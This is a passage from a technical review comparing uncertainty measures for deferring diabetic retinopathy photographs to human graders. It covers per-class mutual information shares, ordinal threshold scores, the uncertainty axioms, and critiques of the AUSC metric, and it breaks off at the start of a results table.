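In the rare-grade example, the third central moment is 0.000384 and the ratio is 0.44, so the check raises a warning. The warning is correct because the share of 0.040 is about a fifth higher than the exact term of 0.033.

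Including the missing term instead of warning about it would make the estimate worse for these four samples. The estimate would fall from 0.040 to 0.022, which is further from the exact value. The full expansion converges to the exact value only if no sample exceeds twice the average, and 0.18 is three times the average. Toure and Stephens reject the correction for a similar reason, since it helps when the samples are close together, but high uncertainty means that they are not. The correction can also make a grade's share of the uncertainty negative.

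The check can miss shares that are too low, as it does for image A. The image's probabilities for grade 0, 0.80 and 0.10, lie equally far from their average, so the third central moment and the skewness ratio are both zero. The same is true of grade 1, so the check flags neither grade. Yet each share is 0.1225 / 0.90 = 0.136, and their total of 0.272 is 12% below the MI of 0.310.

The missing 0.038 comes from terms of fourth order and higher. The fourth-order term, which is the average of (p_k − μ_k)⁴ divided by 12μ_k³, accounts for 0.027 of it. The gap is wider when there are two grades and half the samples assign probability 1 to one grade while the other half assign it to the other. The shares then sum to 0.5 and MI is 0.693, but the skewness ratio is still zero. A low ratio therefore shows that the samples are not lopsided, but the approximation can still be inaccurate.

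Such large symmetrical splits are probably uncommon in retinal screening, where typical MI values are below 0.03. Toure and Stephens found that ranking the 7,948 test photographs by the sum of the shares gave almost the same order as ranking them by exact MI, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 would be identical order). This is good evidence for the sum, but weaker evidence for the share of a rare grade. In their example profile for healthy eyes, the top grade supplies only 5% of the total, so its share could be quite wrong without much effect on the sum.

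The check itself suggests that the rare grades are the weak point:

| Grade | Median skewness ratio | Images below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.012 | 94.6% |
| 1 (mild) | 0.037 | 97.0% |
| 2 (moderate) | 0.124 | 81.6% |
| 3 (severe and proliferative) | 0.218 | 63.4% |

All four grades pass on 57% of the images. Toure and Stephens also report that 68% to 75% of cases in the critical grades pass at a stricter cutoff of 0.1, and 93% to 97% at a looser cutoff of 0.5. A stricter cutoff cannot let more images through, so the 68% to 75% must be calculated differently from the 63.4%. The figures for the 0.1 and 0.5 cutoffs group images by their true grade and are not comparable with the 63.4%.

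In a separate experiment on a set of small pictures of clothing, the number of training examples for one category was cut to a tenth. The average variance for that category rose by a factor of 2.7 and its average share by a factor of 4.2, while the proportion of pictures passing the check fell only from 99% to 94%. But the category's average probability was still 0.73, so this is only weak evidence about grades with an average near 0.06. The approximation was worse with 100 categories, most of which have low probabilities on any given picture. The sum of the shares exceeded MI by 17% for a variational network and by 89% for Monte Carlo dropout.

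### Scoring a trade between safe and critical grades

A critical grade can have a high share without any doubt about whether the eye needs treatment. Suppose four samples give these probabilities:

| Sample | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The shares are 0.067 for each safe grade and 0.025 for each critical grade. But the two critical grades have a combined probability of 0.4 in every sample, so the probability that the eye is critical does not vary. The samples differ only in which safe grade and which critical grade is more likely.

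Toure and Stephens's cross-boundary score (CBEC) is designed to tell such cases from a real conflict over treatment. It looks at every pair of one safe grade i and one critical grade j:

CBEC = Σ_i Σ_j √(C_i × C_j) × max(0, −r_ij)

Here r_ij is the correlation between the two grades' probabilities across the samples. It is −1 if one rises in exact proportion as the other falls, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

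The square root is the geometric mean of the two shares. It is zero if either share is zero, so a pair of grades contributes only if the samples disagree about both. It also dampens errors in the approximation, so if a lopsided set of samples inflates C_j fourfold, the geometric mean only doubles.

The other factor is a gate that keeps a pair only if the correlation is negative, meaning that samples with a higher probability for the critical grade tend to have a lower one for the safe grade. In the table above, the correlation between each safe grade and each critical grade is zero, so CBEC is zero. For image B, grades 0 and 3 have a correlation of −1 and equal shares of 0.136, so CBEC is 0.136. For image A, CBEC is zero because neither critical grade varies.

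Toure and Stephens recommend the largest critical share when the critical grades pass the skewness check, and CBEC when they do not. They point out that the correlation comes directly from the samples and does not depend on the Taylor expansion.

The correlation, however, is unreliable when it is measured from few samples. If two grades' probabilities were unrelated, the correlation measured from 30 draws would typically be within about 0.2 of zero. With five ensemble members, it would typically be off by 0.5 in either direction, and the gate would often open by chance. CBEC also requires someone to set the line between safe and critical grades in advance. It then counts a trade between grades 1 and 2 as much as an equally strong trade between grades 0 and 3.

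### Uncertainty from a single pass

All of these scores need several model samples. Dirichlet-based methods, also known as evidential methods, avoid this by training one network to describe the spread of the samples directly. For each image, the network outputs one positive number per grade, α_k. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Grade k's average probability is α_k / α_0, where α_0 is the sum of the numbers for all grades. The larger α_0 is, the more tightly the distribution is concentrated around these averages.

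Duan and colleagues (2024), whose work Toure and Stephens summarise, used this to obtain a variance for each grade and a covariance for each pair of grades. The variance is

σ_k² = μ_k(1 − μ_k) / (α_0 + 1)

This requires only one pass through the network, which saves a busy service considerable computation. The drawback is that once the averages are fixed, a single number, α_0, determines every variance and covariance. Toure and Stephens object that two images with the same averages and the same α_0 must get identical scores, even if separate networks would disagree about them in different ways.

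The consequences are easy to see by putting the Dirichlet variance into the formula for the per-class share, which gives

C_k = (1 − μ_k) / (2(α_0 + 1))

For any image, the grade with the lowest average probability now has the largest share, and the ranking of the grades adds nothing to what the average prediction already shows. The correlation between any two grades is always negative, so the gate in CBEC can never close. In the four-sample example above, a Dirichlet distribution with the same averages gives grades 0 and 2 a correlation of −0.33, although their correlation in the actual samples is zero.

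### What should a measure of ignorance do?

Some researchers have tried to choose among these formulas by listing properties that any good measure should have. Wimmer and colleagues proposed six such axioms, numbered A0 to A5. Five of them apply to epistemic uncertainty. The table shows which measures meet them when summed over all the grades.

| Axiom, in plain words | Variance | C_k | MI | One-versus-rest MI |
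|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0: it is never negative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A1: it is zero exactly when all samples are identical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A2: it is highest when every possible set of probabilities is equally likely | No | No | No | No |
| A3: it rises when the samples spread out around the same average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A5: it stays the same when all samples shift by the same amount | Yes | No | No | No |

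The remaining axiom, A4, requires aleatoric and total uncertainty to rise when the samples move towards equal probabilities for all grades without spreading out or drawing together. Sale and colleagues prove that the variance-based measures satisfy this for both kinds of uncertainty, but for the entropy-based measures they prove it only for total uncertainty.

None of the measures meets A2, because all of them are highest when the samples are certain but contradict each other. With four grades, the sum of the shares is 1.5 if each sample gives one grade a probability of 1 and the samples are split evenly among the grades. The sum is only 0.3 if every set of probabilities is equally likely. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that A2 is controversial, and it matters little for deferral, where conflict between samples is a useful signal.

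The entry for MI under A3 contradicts part of the literature. Wimmer and colleagues state that MI violates this axiom, and Toure and Stephens repeat the claim and present satisfying A3 as an advantage of the summed shares. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists the claimed violation among the reasons for avoiding MI. But Wimmer and colleagues' example replaces two equally weighted probabilities, 0.45 and 0.95, with an even spread from 0 to 1. This moves the average from 0.70 to 0.50, so A3 does not cover this case.

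Sale and colleagues prove that MI satisfies A3, so the summed shares have no advantage over MI on this point. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) contains a similar proof. MI is the average divergence of the samples from their mean. With the mean held fixed, this divergence is a convex (bowl-shaped) function, so replacing one sample with two on either side of it raises the average.

### Should a score depend on the average?

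That leaves A5 as the only axiom that distinguishes the measures. It also determines how rare grades are scored. Under A5, samples of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.18 must score the same as samples of 0.46, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.62, because the second set is the first with 0.44 added to each number.

Wimmer and colleagues defend the axiom by comparing two models. In one, every probability between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally plausible, and in the other, every probability between 0.45 and 0.85 is. Both ranges have width 0.4, so they seem equally informative, but their MI differs. The paper gives 0.04 and 0.08 bits, respectively. Direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is real but much smaller than printed. Wimmer and colleagues add that if location did matter, the range centred on 0.5 should be more uncertain, but MI ranks it lower.

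More recent work still relies on this argument. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) keeps the axiom on the grounds that a change in location alone should not change uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach* uses per-class variance throughout because variance avoids the violations attributed to mutual information.

Toure and Stephens accept that C_k violates A5 but argue that this violation makes it useful. A score that ignores the average cannot compensate for a rare grade's low maximum variance, and in medicine the rare grades are often the most important.

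In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trace the disagreement to the choice of penalty for a wrong probability. They prove that a disagreement measure in this family is unaffected by shifts if and only if its penalty is quadratic, like squared error. Adopting A5 therefore commits a researcher to squared error, and adopting MI to the logarithmic penalty.

In the examples above, the forecaster gives a probability of 0.06 when the right one is 0.18, or 0.50 when the right one is 0.62. Under squared error, the extra penalty is 0.12² = 0.0144 for both mistakes. Under the logarithmic penalty, it is 0.086 for the first and 0.029 for the second, so the mistake about the rare grade is penalized about three times as heavily.

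For a yes-or-no question, Alamri and colleagues find that MI, the sum of the shares assigned to "yes" and "no", is approximately σ² / (2μ(1 − μ)), which shows how it depends on the average, μ. They also show that MI is always at least twice the variance, and that the gap can be large when some samples lie close to 0 or 1. Neither penalty is better in every respect. With two possible outcomes, the logarithmic penalty for giving some probability to an outcome that is in fact almost impossible has no upper limit, whereas the squared-error penalty does.

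If the axiom amounts to a choice of penalty, the right choice for a screening service depends on which differences in probability would change a patient's care, and general intuitions about ignorance cannot settle it. A service that refers anyone whose probability of severe disease is at least 0.10 would refer a patient at 0.18 but not one at 0.02, and would refer patients at both 0.46 and 0.62. Only the disagreement between 0.02 and 0.18 affects referral there, and C_k gives it the higher score, while variance scores both disagreements equally. For a service that refers only above 0.50, only the disagreement between 0.46 and 0.62 would affect referral, so C_k would rank the two in the wrong order.

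## How can a score account for the distance between grades?

Per-class scores ignore the order of the grades. The score for grade 3 treats grades 2 and 0 alike, as "not grade 3", although grade 2 is one grade away and grade 0 is three. Haas and Hüllermeier point out that adding up the scores does not help, because the total ignores order just as MI does.

Specifying which grades are critical is enough to separate images A and B, but it doesn't account for how far apart the grades are. Suppose that half the samples for an image D give (0.05, 0.80, 0.10, 0.05) and the other half give (0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.05). D's samples are split between mild and moderate disease, while B's are split between no disease and severe disease. Yet D and B have the same MI (0.310), the same largest critical share (0.136) and the same CBEC (0.136).

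### Treating the grade as a number

The simplest remedy is to use the grade numbers in the calculation. Each model sample s then has a mean grade, m_s = Σ_k k × p_k^(s). If m is the average of these means, the variance of the grade splits into two parts:

Σ_k μ_k (k − m)² = (1/S) Σ_s Σ_k p_k^(s) (k − m_s)² + (1/S) Σ_s (m_s − m)²

total = aleatoric + epistemic

The epistemic part measures how far apart the samples' mean grades are. For image A the means are 0.35 and 1.05, which gives a score of 0.12. Image D also scores 0.12, from means of 1.15 and 1.85. For image B the means are 0.45 and 2.55, which gives a score of 1.10, nine times as high.

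This calculation assumes that all steps on the scale are equal. Haas and Hüllermeier call that assumption hard to justify in theory, though often plausible in practice. The assumption is doubtful in retinal screening, because only the step from mild to moderate disease crosses the referral threshold.

A less obvious weakness is that differences between samples can cancel out in the mean grade. Suppose half the samples give (0.70, 0, 0, 0.30) and half give (0.10, 0.90, 0, 0). The mean grade is 0.9 in every sample, so the epistemic part is zero. The predicted label is "mild", but half the samples give severe disease a probability of 0.30 and the other half give it zero. All of the variance counts as aleatoric, so a service that deferred images based only on the epistemic part would not defer this one.

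### Splitting the scale at each threshold

Haas and Hüllermeier's own proposal avoids the cancellation by asking a different set of yes-or-no questions. With four grades there are three: is the grade above 0, above 1, above 2? For each threshold k, a sample's probability of "yes" is the sum of its probabilities for all higher grades:

q_k^(s) = Σ_{j>k} p_j^(s)

Any measure for a yes-or-no question can then be applied at each threshold. With h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, the MI version is

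threshold MI = Σ_k [ h(average of q_k^(s)) − average of h(q_k^(s)) ]

Haas and Hüllermeier combine the thresholds with a plain sum. A variance-based version instead computes the variance of q_k across the samples at each threshold k and sums these variances.

For image A, the samples disagree only about whether the grade is above 0, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.90. That threshold contributes 0.275 and the other two contribute nothing. For image B, the samples disagree at every threshold:

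| Threshold | First half | Second half | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0? | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.275 |
| Above 1? | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.270 |
| Above 2? | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.275 |
| Sum | | | 0.821 |

A disagreement between distant grades scores higher because it crosses more thresholds. If half the samples put all their probability on grade i and the other half put it all on grade j, the variance version of the score is 0.25 × |i − j|. The variance of the numeric grade would be 0.25 × (i − j)², which gives much more weight to the widest splits.

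The two methods also change what counts as the greatest total uncertainty. Ordinary entropy is highest when all four grades are equally likely. In their companion paper, Haas and Hüllermeier argue that uncertainty on an ordered scale should be highest when the probability is split evenly between the lowest and highest grades, a principle they take from social scientists' measures of polarised opinion in surveys. The variance of the numeric grade is 2.25 for that split and 1.25 for four equally likely grades. The difference is smaller for entropy summed over the thresholds, at 2.08 against 1.82.

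A plain sum still weights every threshold equally, which is close to assuming equal steps. It scores image D at 0.270, slightly below the harmless image A, because each involves one threshold and the two thresholds count the same, even though only D's separates safe from critical grades. The sum also depends on how finely the scale is divided. If Toure and Stephens had not merged the severe and proliferative grades, a split between healthy and proliferative disease would have crossed four thresholds instead of three.

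Weights can correct this. The companion paper gives a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and suggests raising the outermost weights when mistakes about the extreme grades are most serious. A screening service would probably want the largest weight in the middle. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give 0.069 for image A, 0.135 for D and 0.273 for B, which is the order a clinician would choose. Haas and Hüllermeier use only the plain sum in their experiments.

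### A single threshold between safe and critical grades

Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the *boundary MI*. Let q_s be the probability that sample s gives to all the critical grades together. Then

boundary MI = h(average of q_s) − average of h(q_s)

The boundary MI is ordinary MI for the question "is this eye critical?". It requires choosing where the boundary lies, but no Taylor expansion, skewness check or correlation. By the chain rule for information, the full MI is exactly the boundary MI plus the disagreement about which grade applies within the safe or critical group. The boundary MI makes up 0.270 of image B's full MI of 0.310, and none of image A's.

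The last row of the next table is the earlier example of doubt about a rare grade.

| Image | Samples split between | MI | Variance of numeric grade | Threshold MI | Boundary MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grades 0 and 1 | 0.310 | 0.12 | 0.275 | 0 |
| D | Grades 1 and 2 | 0.310 | 0.12 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| B | Grades 0 and 3 | 0.310 | 1.10 | 0.821 | 0.270 |
| Rare-grade doubt | Low and very low probability of grade 3 | 0.026 | 0.02 | 0.065 | 0.021 |

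Only the boundary MI ranks the rare-grade eye above image A, though the eye's score is still low because the critical grades have a low average probability. The boundary MI also doesn't distinguish D from B, because it doesn't account for distance between grades within each group. That is acceptable for a service that counts every critical miss equally, but a service that considers a missed severe case worse than a missed moderate one would prefer a weighted sum.

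Toure and Stephens did not test the boundary MI. The closest of the ten scores they compared on retinal photographs adds up the one-versus-rest MI of each critical grade, but this sum can be high when the boundary MI is zero. Suppose an image's samples are split between grades 2 and 3 in the way that image A's are split between 0 and 1. Every sample then gives the critical grades a combined probability of 0.90, so there is almost no risk of a critical miss and the boundary MI is zero. But the sum of one-versus-rest scores is 0.551, twice its value for image B, because it counts the disagreement once for each critical grade.

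The scores depend heavily on where the boundary is set. If a service set it one grade higher, between moderate and severe disease, image D would score zero and image B would score 0.275.

### Tests on 23 tabular datasets

Haas and Hüllermeier tested the numeric and threshold measures on 23 standard datasets with ordered labels. These are tables of measurements with 74 to 4,898 rows and three to ten classes, on subjects such as wine quality, car fuel consumption and heart disease. The main experiments used ensembles of ten gradient-boosted tree models, each built from many small decision trees and trained on random halves of the data. A second set of experiments used small neural networks with three hidden layers.

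For each uncertainty measure, Haas and Hüllermeier deferred the most uncertain cases first and assumed that a human then answered them correctly. They scored each measure by its *prediction rejection ratio*, which is the improvement over random deferral divided by the improvement from a perfect ranking. A ratio of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than random, and negative values are worse than random. They calculated the ratio for the misclassification rate, which counts all errors equally, and for the mean absolute error, which weights each error by how many grades off it is.

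Their tables list every dataset separately. Averaging the epistemic scores over all 23 gives:

| Score | Trees, misclassification rate | Trees, mean absolute error | Networks, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-class variance, summed | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| MI | 0.363 | 0.351 | 0.361 |
| Threshold MI | 0.358 | 0.357 | 0.367 |
| Threshold variance | 0.370 | 0.364 | 0.375 |
| Variance of numeric grade | 0.377 | 0.371 | 0.381 |

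The scores that use distance do better on mean absolute error, but the gains are small. Replacing MI with threshold MI raises the average by about 0.006 for both kinds of model. Much of the improvement comes from using variance instead of entropy.

Haas and Hüllermeier compared the measures by their ranks across datasets. The two distance-based variance measures were significantly better than the rest for epistemic uncertainty in the tree ensembles, with both kinds of error combined. Threshold variance ranked first overall when aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty were pooled. The three distance-based measures beat the others on mean absolute error, but no measure was significantly better on the misclassification rate. For total uncertainty alone, the differences were not significant.

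On some datasets, accounting for distance can improve the ratio for mean absolute error but worsen the ratio for the misclassification rate. On a contraceptive choice dataset (1,473 rows, three classes), switching the aleatoric score from entropy to the variance of the numeric grade raised the ratio for mean absolute error from 0.218 to 0.294 and lowered the ratio for the misclassification rate from 0.360 to 0.252. The effect was similar but weaker for the epistemic scores on a heart disease dataset (303 rows, five classes), where replacing MI with numeric variance raised the ratio for mean absolute error from 0.519 to 0.535 and lowered the ratio for the misclassification rate from 0.559 to 0.541. Haas and Hüllermeier recommend numeric variance for models that tend to make large errors and threshold variance otherwise.

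These results provide little evidence about critical misses. Mean absolute error penalises labelling a healthy eye severe as much as labelling a severe eye healthy, and confusing grades 0 and 1 as much as confusing grades 1 and 2. The experiments also did not include a score for a single, chosen boundary between grades.

### Losses built for ordered grades

Developers can also build the order of the grades into the loss, the penalty they train the model to minimise. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true grade. It ignores order, but its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. Statisticians call a loss with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

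Some losses that penalise distance lack this property. Haas and Hüllermeier give the example of three equally likely grades. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts one third for each, whereas a loss based on absolute distance is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the middle grade. The effect is worse for an ambiguous eye whose true probabilities are (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45). The expected distance is 1.5 grades for an answer of 0 or 3 and 1.4 for an answer of 1 or 2, so the loss favours putting all the probability on one of the two least likely grades. The model's output would then no longer show that the eye might be either healthy or severely diseased, and no score computed from that output could recover this information.

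In the experiments, models trained with cross-entropy achieved higher rejection ratios than models trained with three methods designed for ordered labels, and most of the differences were significant. The worst results came from a loss based on quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises errors by their squared distance. Haas and Hüllermeier attribute the weaker results to predictions concentrated in a single narrow peak, which leaves less spread for an uncertainty score to measure.

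That explanation fits the kappa loss better than the squared earth mover's distance, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities at each threshold. Haas and Hüllermeier note that this loss is equivalent to the ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule, so it does not reward false certainty as absolute distance does. It also gave the best-calibrated probabilities in their comparison, with an average calibration error of 0.017, against 0.040 for the best model trained with cross-entropy. The argument about incentives does not explain the loss's lower rejection ratios in the experiments. For the third method, which spreads each training label over neighbouring grades, the ensemble members differed in the amount of smoothing instead of their training data, so the loss was not the only thing that changed.

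Researchers are still developing ordinal losses for medicine. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026), for example, proposes an ordinal version of cross-entropy. A team that adopts such a loss to improve accuracy should check separately whether the model's uncertainty still identifies its errors.

### Evidence from medical images

Haas and Hüllermeier did not test any images, medical or otherwise, and name image datasets as future work. The journal version, Haas and Hüllermeier (2026), also reports tabular benchmarks. The lack of image tests matters because retinal networks differ from the tested models in size and training, and because severe grades are rare in screening.

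The closest image studies use related methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2026) combines thresholds on the severity scale with an evidential network, the single-pass approach described earlier, and reports better accuracy and better-calibrated uncertainty. This supports using the order of the grades in a retinal model, but the system also includes a new way of focusing on different parts of the image, so the gains cannot be credited to the thresholds alone. Other studies produce sets of plausible grades instead of a disagreement score. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) does this for retinal photographs, and *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) does it for several ordinal image datasets.

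## Do per-class scores catch more missed cases of diabetic retinopathy?

Toure and Stephens's deferral experiment is the most direct test of per-class scores on medical images. The best per-class score improved on mutual information by 35% in AUSC, their main measure. The improvement is about 11 missed cases out of 400 at a level of deferral that a clinic might use. A different score was best when they used a different type of network.

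### Ten scores on one network

Toure and Stephens pooled 39,970 photographs from three public collections: 35,108 from EyePACS, 3,662 from APTOS 2019 and 1,200 from Messidor-2. They used 28,018 for training, 4,004 for validation and 7,948 for testing, and kept each patient's photographs in the same set. The main classifier was a Bayesian version of EfficientNet-B4, a standard image network. For each photograph, it produced 30 sets of probabilities for the four merged grades, one from each model sample.

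They then ranked the test photographs by each of ten scores and deferred the most uncertain first. Four of the scores don't depend on which grades are critical: entropy, MI, 1 minus the highest average probability, and the variance summed over all grades. Five others use only the critical grades, and the last, CBEC, uses pairs of one safe and one critical grade.

| Score | AUSC | Critical miss rate at 80% coverage | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
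|---|---|---|---|
| Largest critical share (C_k) | 0.285 | 0.302 | 82.7% |
| Sum of critical shares | 0.327 | 0.321 | 83.1% |
| CBEC | 0.416 | 0.335 | 84.0% |
| MI | 0.436 | 0.339 | 83.8% |
| One-versus-rest MI, summed over critical grades | 0.452 | 0.367 | 83.8% |
| Variance, summed over all grades | 0.457 | 0.341 | 84.0% |
| Entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 | 84.2% |
| Largest critical variance | 0.606 | 0.379 | 84.2% |
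| 1 − maximum probability | 0.639 | 0.439 | 84.6% |
| Variance, summed over critical grades | 0.650 | 0.409 | 84.3% |
| Random deferral (calculated) | 0.369 | 0.369 | 79.4% |

The largest critical share has the lowest area, 35% below MI and 56% below the summed critical variance. To check that this did not depend on a few photographs, Toure and Stephens drew 200 random resamples of the test set, and the share had a lower area than MI in every one. They call their margins of error 95% intervals, but the margin of 0.013 on the rate of 0.302 equals one standard error for the 1,293 critical images kept. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

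Variance performed worse when restricted to the critical grades, with the area rising from 0.457 to 0.650. This is consistent with boundary suppression, in which variance can only reach low values for rare grades, so the flag tends to select eyes that the network would already label critical.

The last row of the table shows the area for random deferral, which equals the miss rate before deferral (655 of 1,777 critical images, or 0.369). Eight of the ten scores, including MI, have a larger area. Taken at face value, this result means a clinic would do better to choose images for the reader at random than by MI.

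### Counting missed patients

Counting patients shows that this conclusion is wrong. At 80% coverage, a human reads about 1,590 of the 7,948 photographs. Toure and Stephens report how many critical images three of the flags keep: 1,293 for the largest critical share, 1,183 for MI and about 1,029 for entropy (calculated from a deferral rate of 42.1%). Multiplying these counts by the critical miss rates gives the number of misses that remain.

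| Flag | Misses sent to the reader | Other critical images sent | Safe images sent | Misses remaining | Critical miss rate | Misses remaining, as a share of all 1,777 critical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 655 | 0.369 | 0.37 |
| Random | 131 | 224 | 1,235 | 524 | 0.369 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 242 | 506 | 842 | 413 | 0.401 | 0.23 |
| MI | 254 | 340 | 996 | 401 | 0.339 | 0.23 |
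| Largest critical share | 265 | 219 | 1,106 | 390 | 0.302 | 0.22 |

Deferring by entropy catches nearly twice as many misses as deferring at random, yet its critical miss rate is higher than if nothing were deferred. This is because entropy also sends the reader 506 critical images that the network had already labelled critical. Removing them from the kept images makes the remaining misses a larger fraction of that group. Those patients come to no harm, because the reader will presumably refer them too.

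The same effect inflates the advantage of C_k over MI. Switching from MI to C_k lowers the rate from 0.339 to 0.302 (11%), but lowers the number of missed patients only from 401 to 390 (3%). If the MI flag had left 390 misses and nothing else had changed, its rate would have been 0.333. Catching more misses therefore accounts for only about one sixth of the improvement in the rate. The rest comes from keeping more critical images that the network had labelled critical.

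Toure and Stephens see it as a strength that the C_k flag defers fewer critical images and that the model makes fewer mistakes on those it keeps. This is reasonable if a service wants the model to handle as many sick patients as possible. However, it doesn't save the reader any time, because all the flags defer the same number of images and C_k defers more safe images in place of critical ones. C_k also leaves more errors overall among the kept images, about 1,100 compared with 1,030 for MI, although most of the extra errors are less dangerous than a critical miss.

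A difference of 11 misses could also be due to chance. It would be within two standard errors of zero if the two flags disagreed on 31 or more of the 655 misses. They probably disagree on more than that, because one defers 484 critical images and the other defers 594.

The recount does support deferral by uncertainty in general. A reader finds one miss in every 12 photographs selected at random, and one in every six or seven selected using any of these three scores. The choice of score changes the total by at most 23 patients. With all three, about 60% of the original misses are not deferred to a reader.

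### Why the area exaggerates the difference

C_k and MI differ by 0.037 in miss rate at 80% coverage but by 0.151 in AUSC. Most of the AUSC gap comes from coverages that few clinics would use. If the miss rates change linearly between 100% and 80% coverage, that range contributes only about 0.004 of the 0.151. The other 97% comes from settings in which the reader handles more than a fifth of the photographs, and sometimes nearly all of them.

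The critical miss rate can become extreme at very low coverage. Suppose a flag keeps only the 795 photographs with the lowest entropy, a tenth of the test set. Because 70% of the eyes in the set are healthy, the network will probably label nearly all of these photographs healthy. If ten of them show critical disease, the network will miss nearly all ten, and the rate will be close to 100%. A flag that also keeps some eyes confidently labelled critical will have a much lower rate, even if it misses the same ten patients. This probably explains why entropy has an area of 0.604 when its rate at 80% coverage is 0.401.

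*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) makes a general argument against areas of this kind. At one fixed setting, the error rate among kept cases is the probability that a label is wrong, given that the model kept the patient's image. Traub and colleagues consider this useful for telling patients their own risk. But the rate describes a different group of patients at each coverage, so averaging it over all coverages has no clear meaning.

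The averaging also weights confident errors heavily. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses the usual area as a weighted sum of errors. Each error's weight is −ln r, where r is the fraction of images on which the model is at least as confident. An error at the top 1% mark has a weight of 4.6, and one in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, so the first counts 6.6 times as much. The imbalance is even larger for the critical miss rate if critical images are scarce among those with the highest confidence, because each miss is then divided by a smaller number.

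Traub and colleagues propose a measure called the generalised risk, which divides the remaining errors by all cases, including the deferred ones. It never rises as the model defers more images. Each error's weight becomes 1 − r, so the most confident errors count about twice as much as those in the middle. The last column of the patient table applies the same idea to critical images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also describes the area under the generalised risk curve as a correction for bias towards low coverage.

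The choice of measure often changes which method looks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and switching from the usual area to their own changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the usual area gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of its errors. The better method scored worse because of a handful of very confident errors, many of them on ambiguous or wrongly labelled pictures.

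Wrong labels are a concern for retinal photographs too. *HierarchiRetina* (Uddin, Farhan and colleagues, 2026) pools six public collections, including the three used here, and lists as a limitation that most images were graded only once, with no second reader to settle doubtful cases. Some of the network's most confident "misses" may therefore be healthy eyes mislabelled as diseased, and AUSC gives these cases the most weight.

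A further criticism is that the area does not reflect how harmful each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026), which deals with language models, proves that two systems can have the same area when one makes much more harmful errors, and that the area can rank two systems in the wrong order. Toure and Stephens avoid the worst of this problem by counting only critical misses. But they still give each of the 107 severely diseased eyes that the network labelled healthy the same weight as each of the 548 moderate ones, and they do not report how many of the 107 each flag defers.

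AUSC is still useful to a researcher who does not know how a clinic will set its threshold, because a score with a low area keeps the miss rate low across a wide range of settings. For a service that can defer perhaps 10% to 30% of its images, a better summary would be the number of misses remaining over only that range. Traub and colleagues suggest such a partial area for applications where some coverages are irrelevant. Computing it for these ten scores would require the number of critical images kept at each coverage, which the published rates do not include.

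### A simpler score with the same result

The main comparison of ten scores does not include the boundary MI, which is ordinary MI for the single question "is this eye critical?" Toure and Stephens report in a footnote that its AUSC was 0.284, against 0.285 for the largest critical share, C_k. The two were nearly tied across the 200 resamples, with the boundary MI having the lower AUSC in 49.5% and C_k in 50.5%.

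They left it out because it does not belong to the C_k framework and because it produced undefined values when the average probability of the safe grades was very close to 0 or 1. The first reason does not matter to a clinic. The second looks like a programming problem with a standard solution, since the entropy formula involves 0 × ln 0, which is zero by convention. Adding a tiny constant, as they already do when computing C_k, would also work. But they do not say how many images had undefined values or where the program ranked them, so the figure of 0.284 needs confirming.

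If it holds, a service can match the best result on this network without the Taylor expansion, the skewness check or a separate score for each grade.

The tie is not very surprising, because the two scores can be nearly equal. Applying the approximation behind C_k to the two answers "critical" and "safe" gives a boundary MI of about σ² / (2q(1 − q)), where q and σ² are the mean and variance of the combined probability of the critical grades. The share of a single critical grade k is σ_k² / (2μ_k), where μ_k and σ_k² are the mean and variance of that grade's probability. If one critical grade holds nearly all the critical probability and q is 0.1, the two scores differ by about 11%. Both therefore give extra weight to disagreement about an unlikely critical grade and leave out disagreement between the two safe grades.

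The other scores suggest that each of these features contributes. MI gives extra weight to unlikely grades but also counts harmless disagreement, and its area is 0.436. The critical variances exclude the safe grades but lack the weighting, and their areas are above 0.6. One-versus-rest MI has the weighting and covers only the critical grades, but it also counts disagreement between moderate and severe disease, and its area is 0.452.

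CBEC does not fit this account. It focuses more strictly than C_k on trades between safe and critical grades, but its area on this network is 0.416, hardly better than MI's. Toure and Stephens found that its area was lower than MI's in 95% of resamples, just short of their standard for significance.

### A different winner on other networks

Toure and Stephens repeated the test with two other sources of model samples, an ordinary EfficientNet-B4 with Monte Carlo dropout and their five-network ensemble. The table gives AUSC, with the critical miss rate at 80% coverage in brackets.

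| Score | Bayesian network | Dropout | Ensemble |
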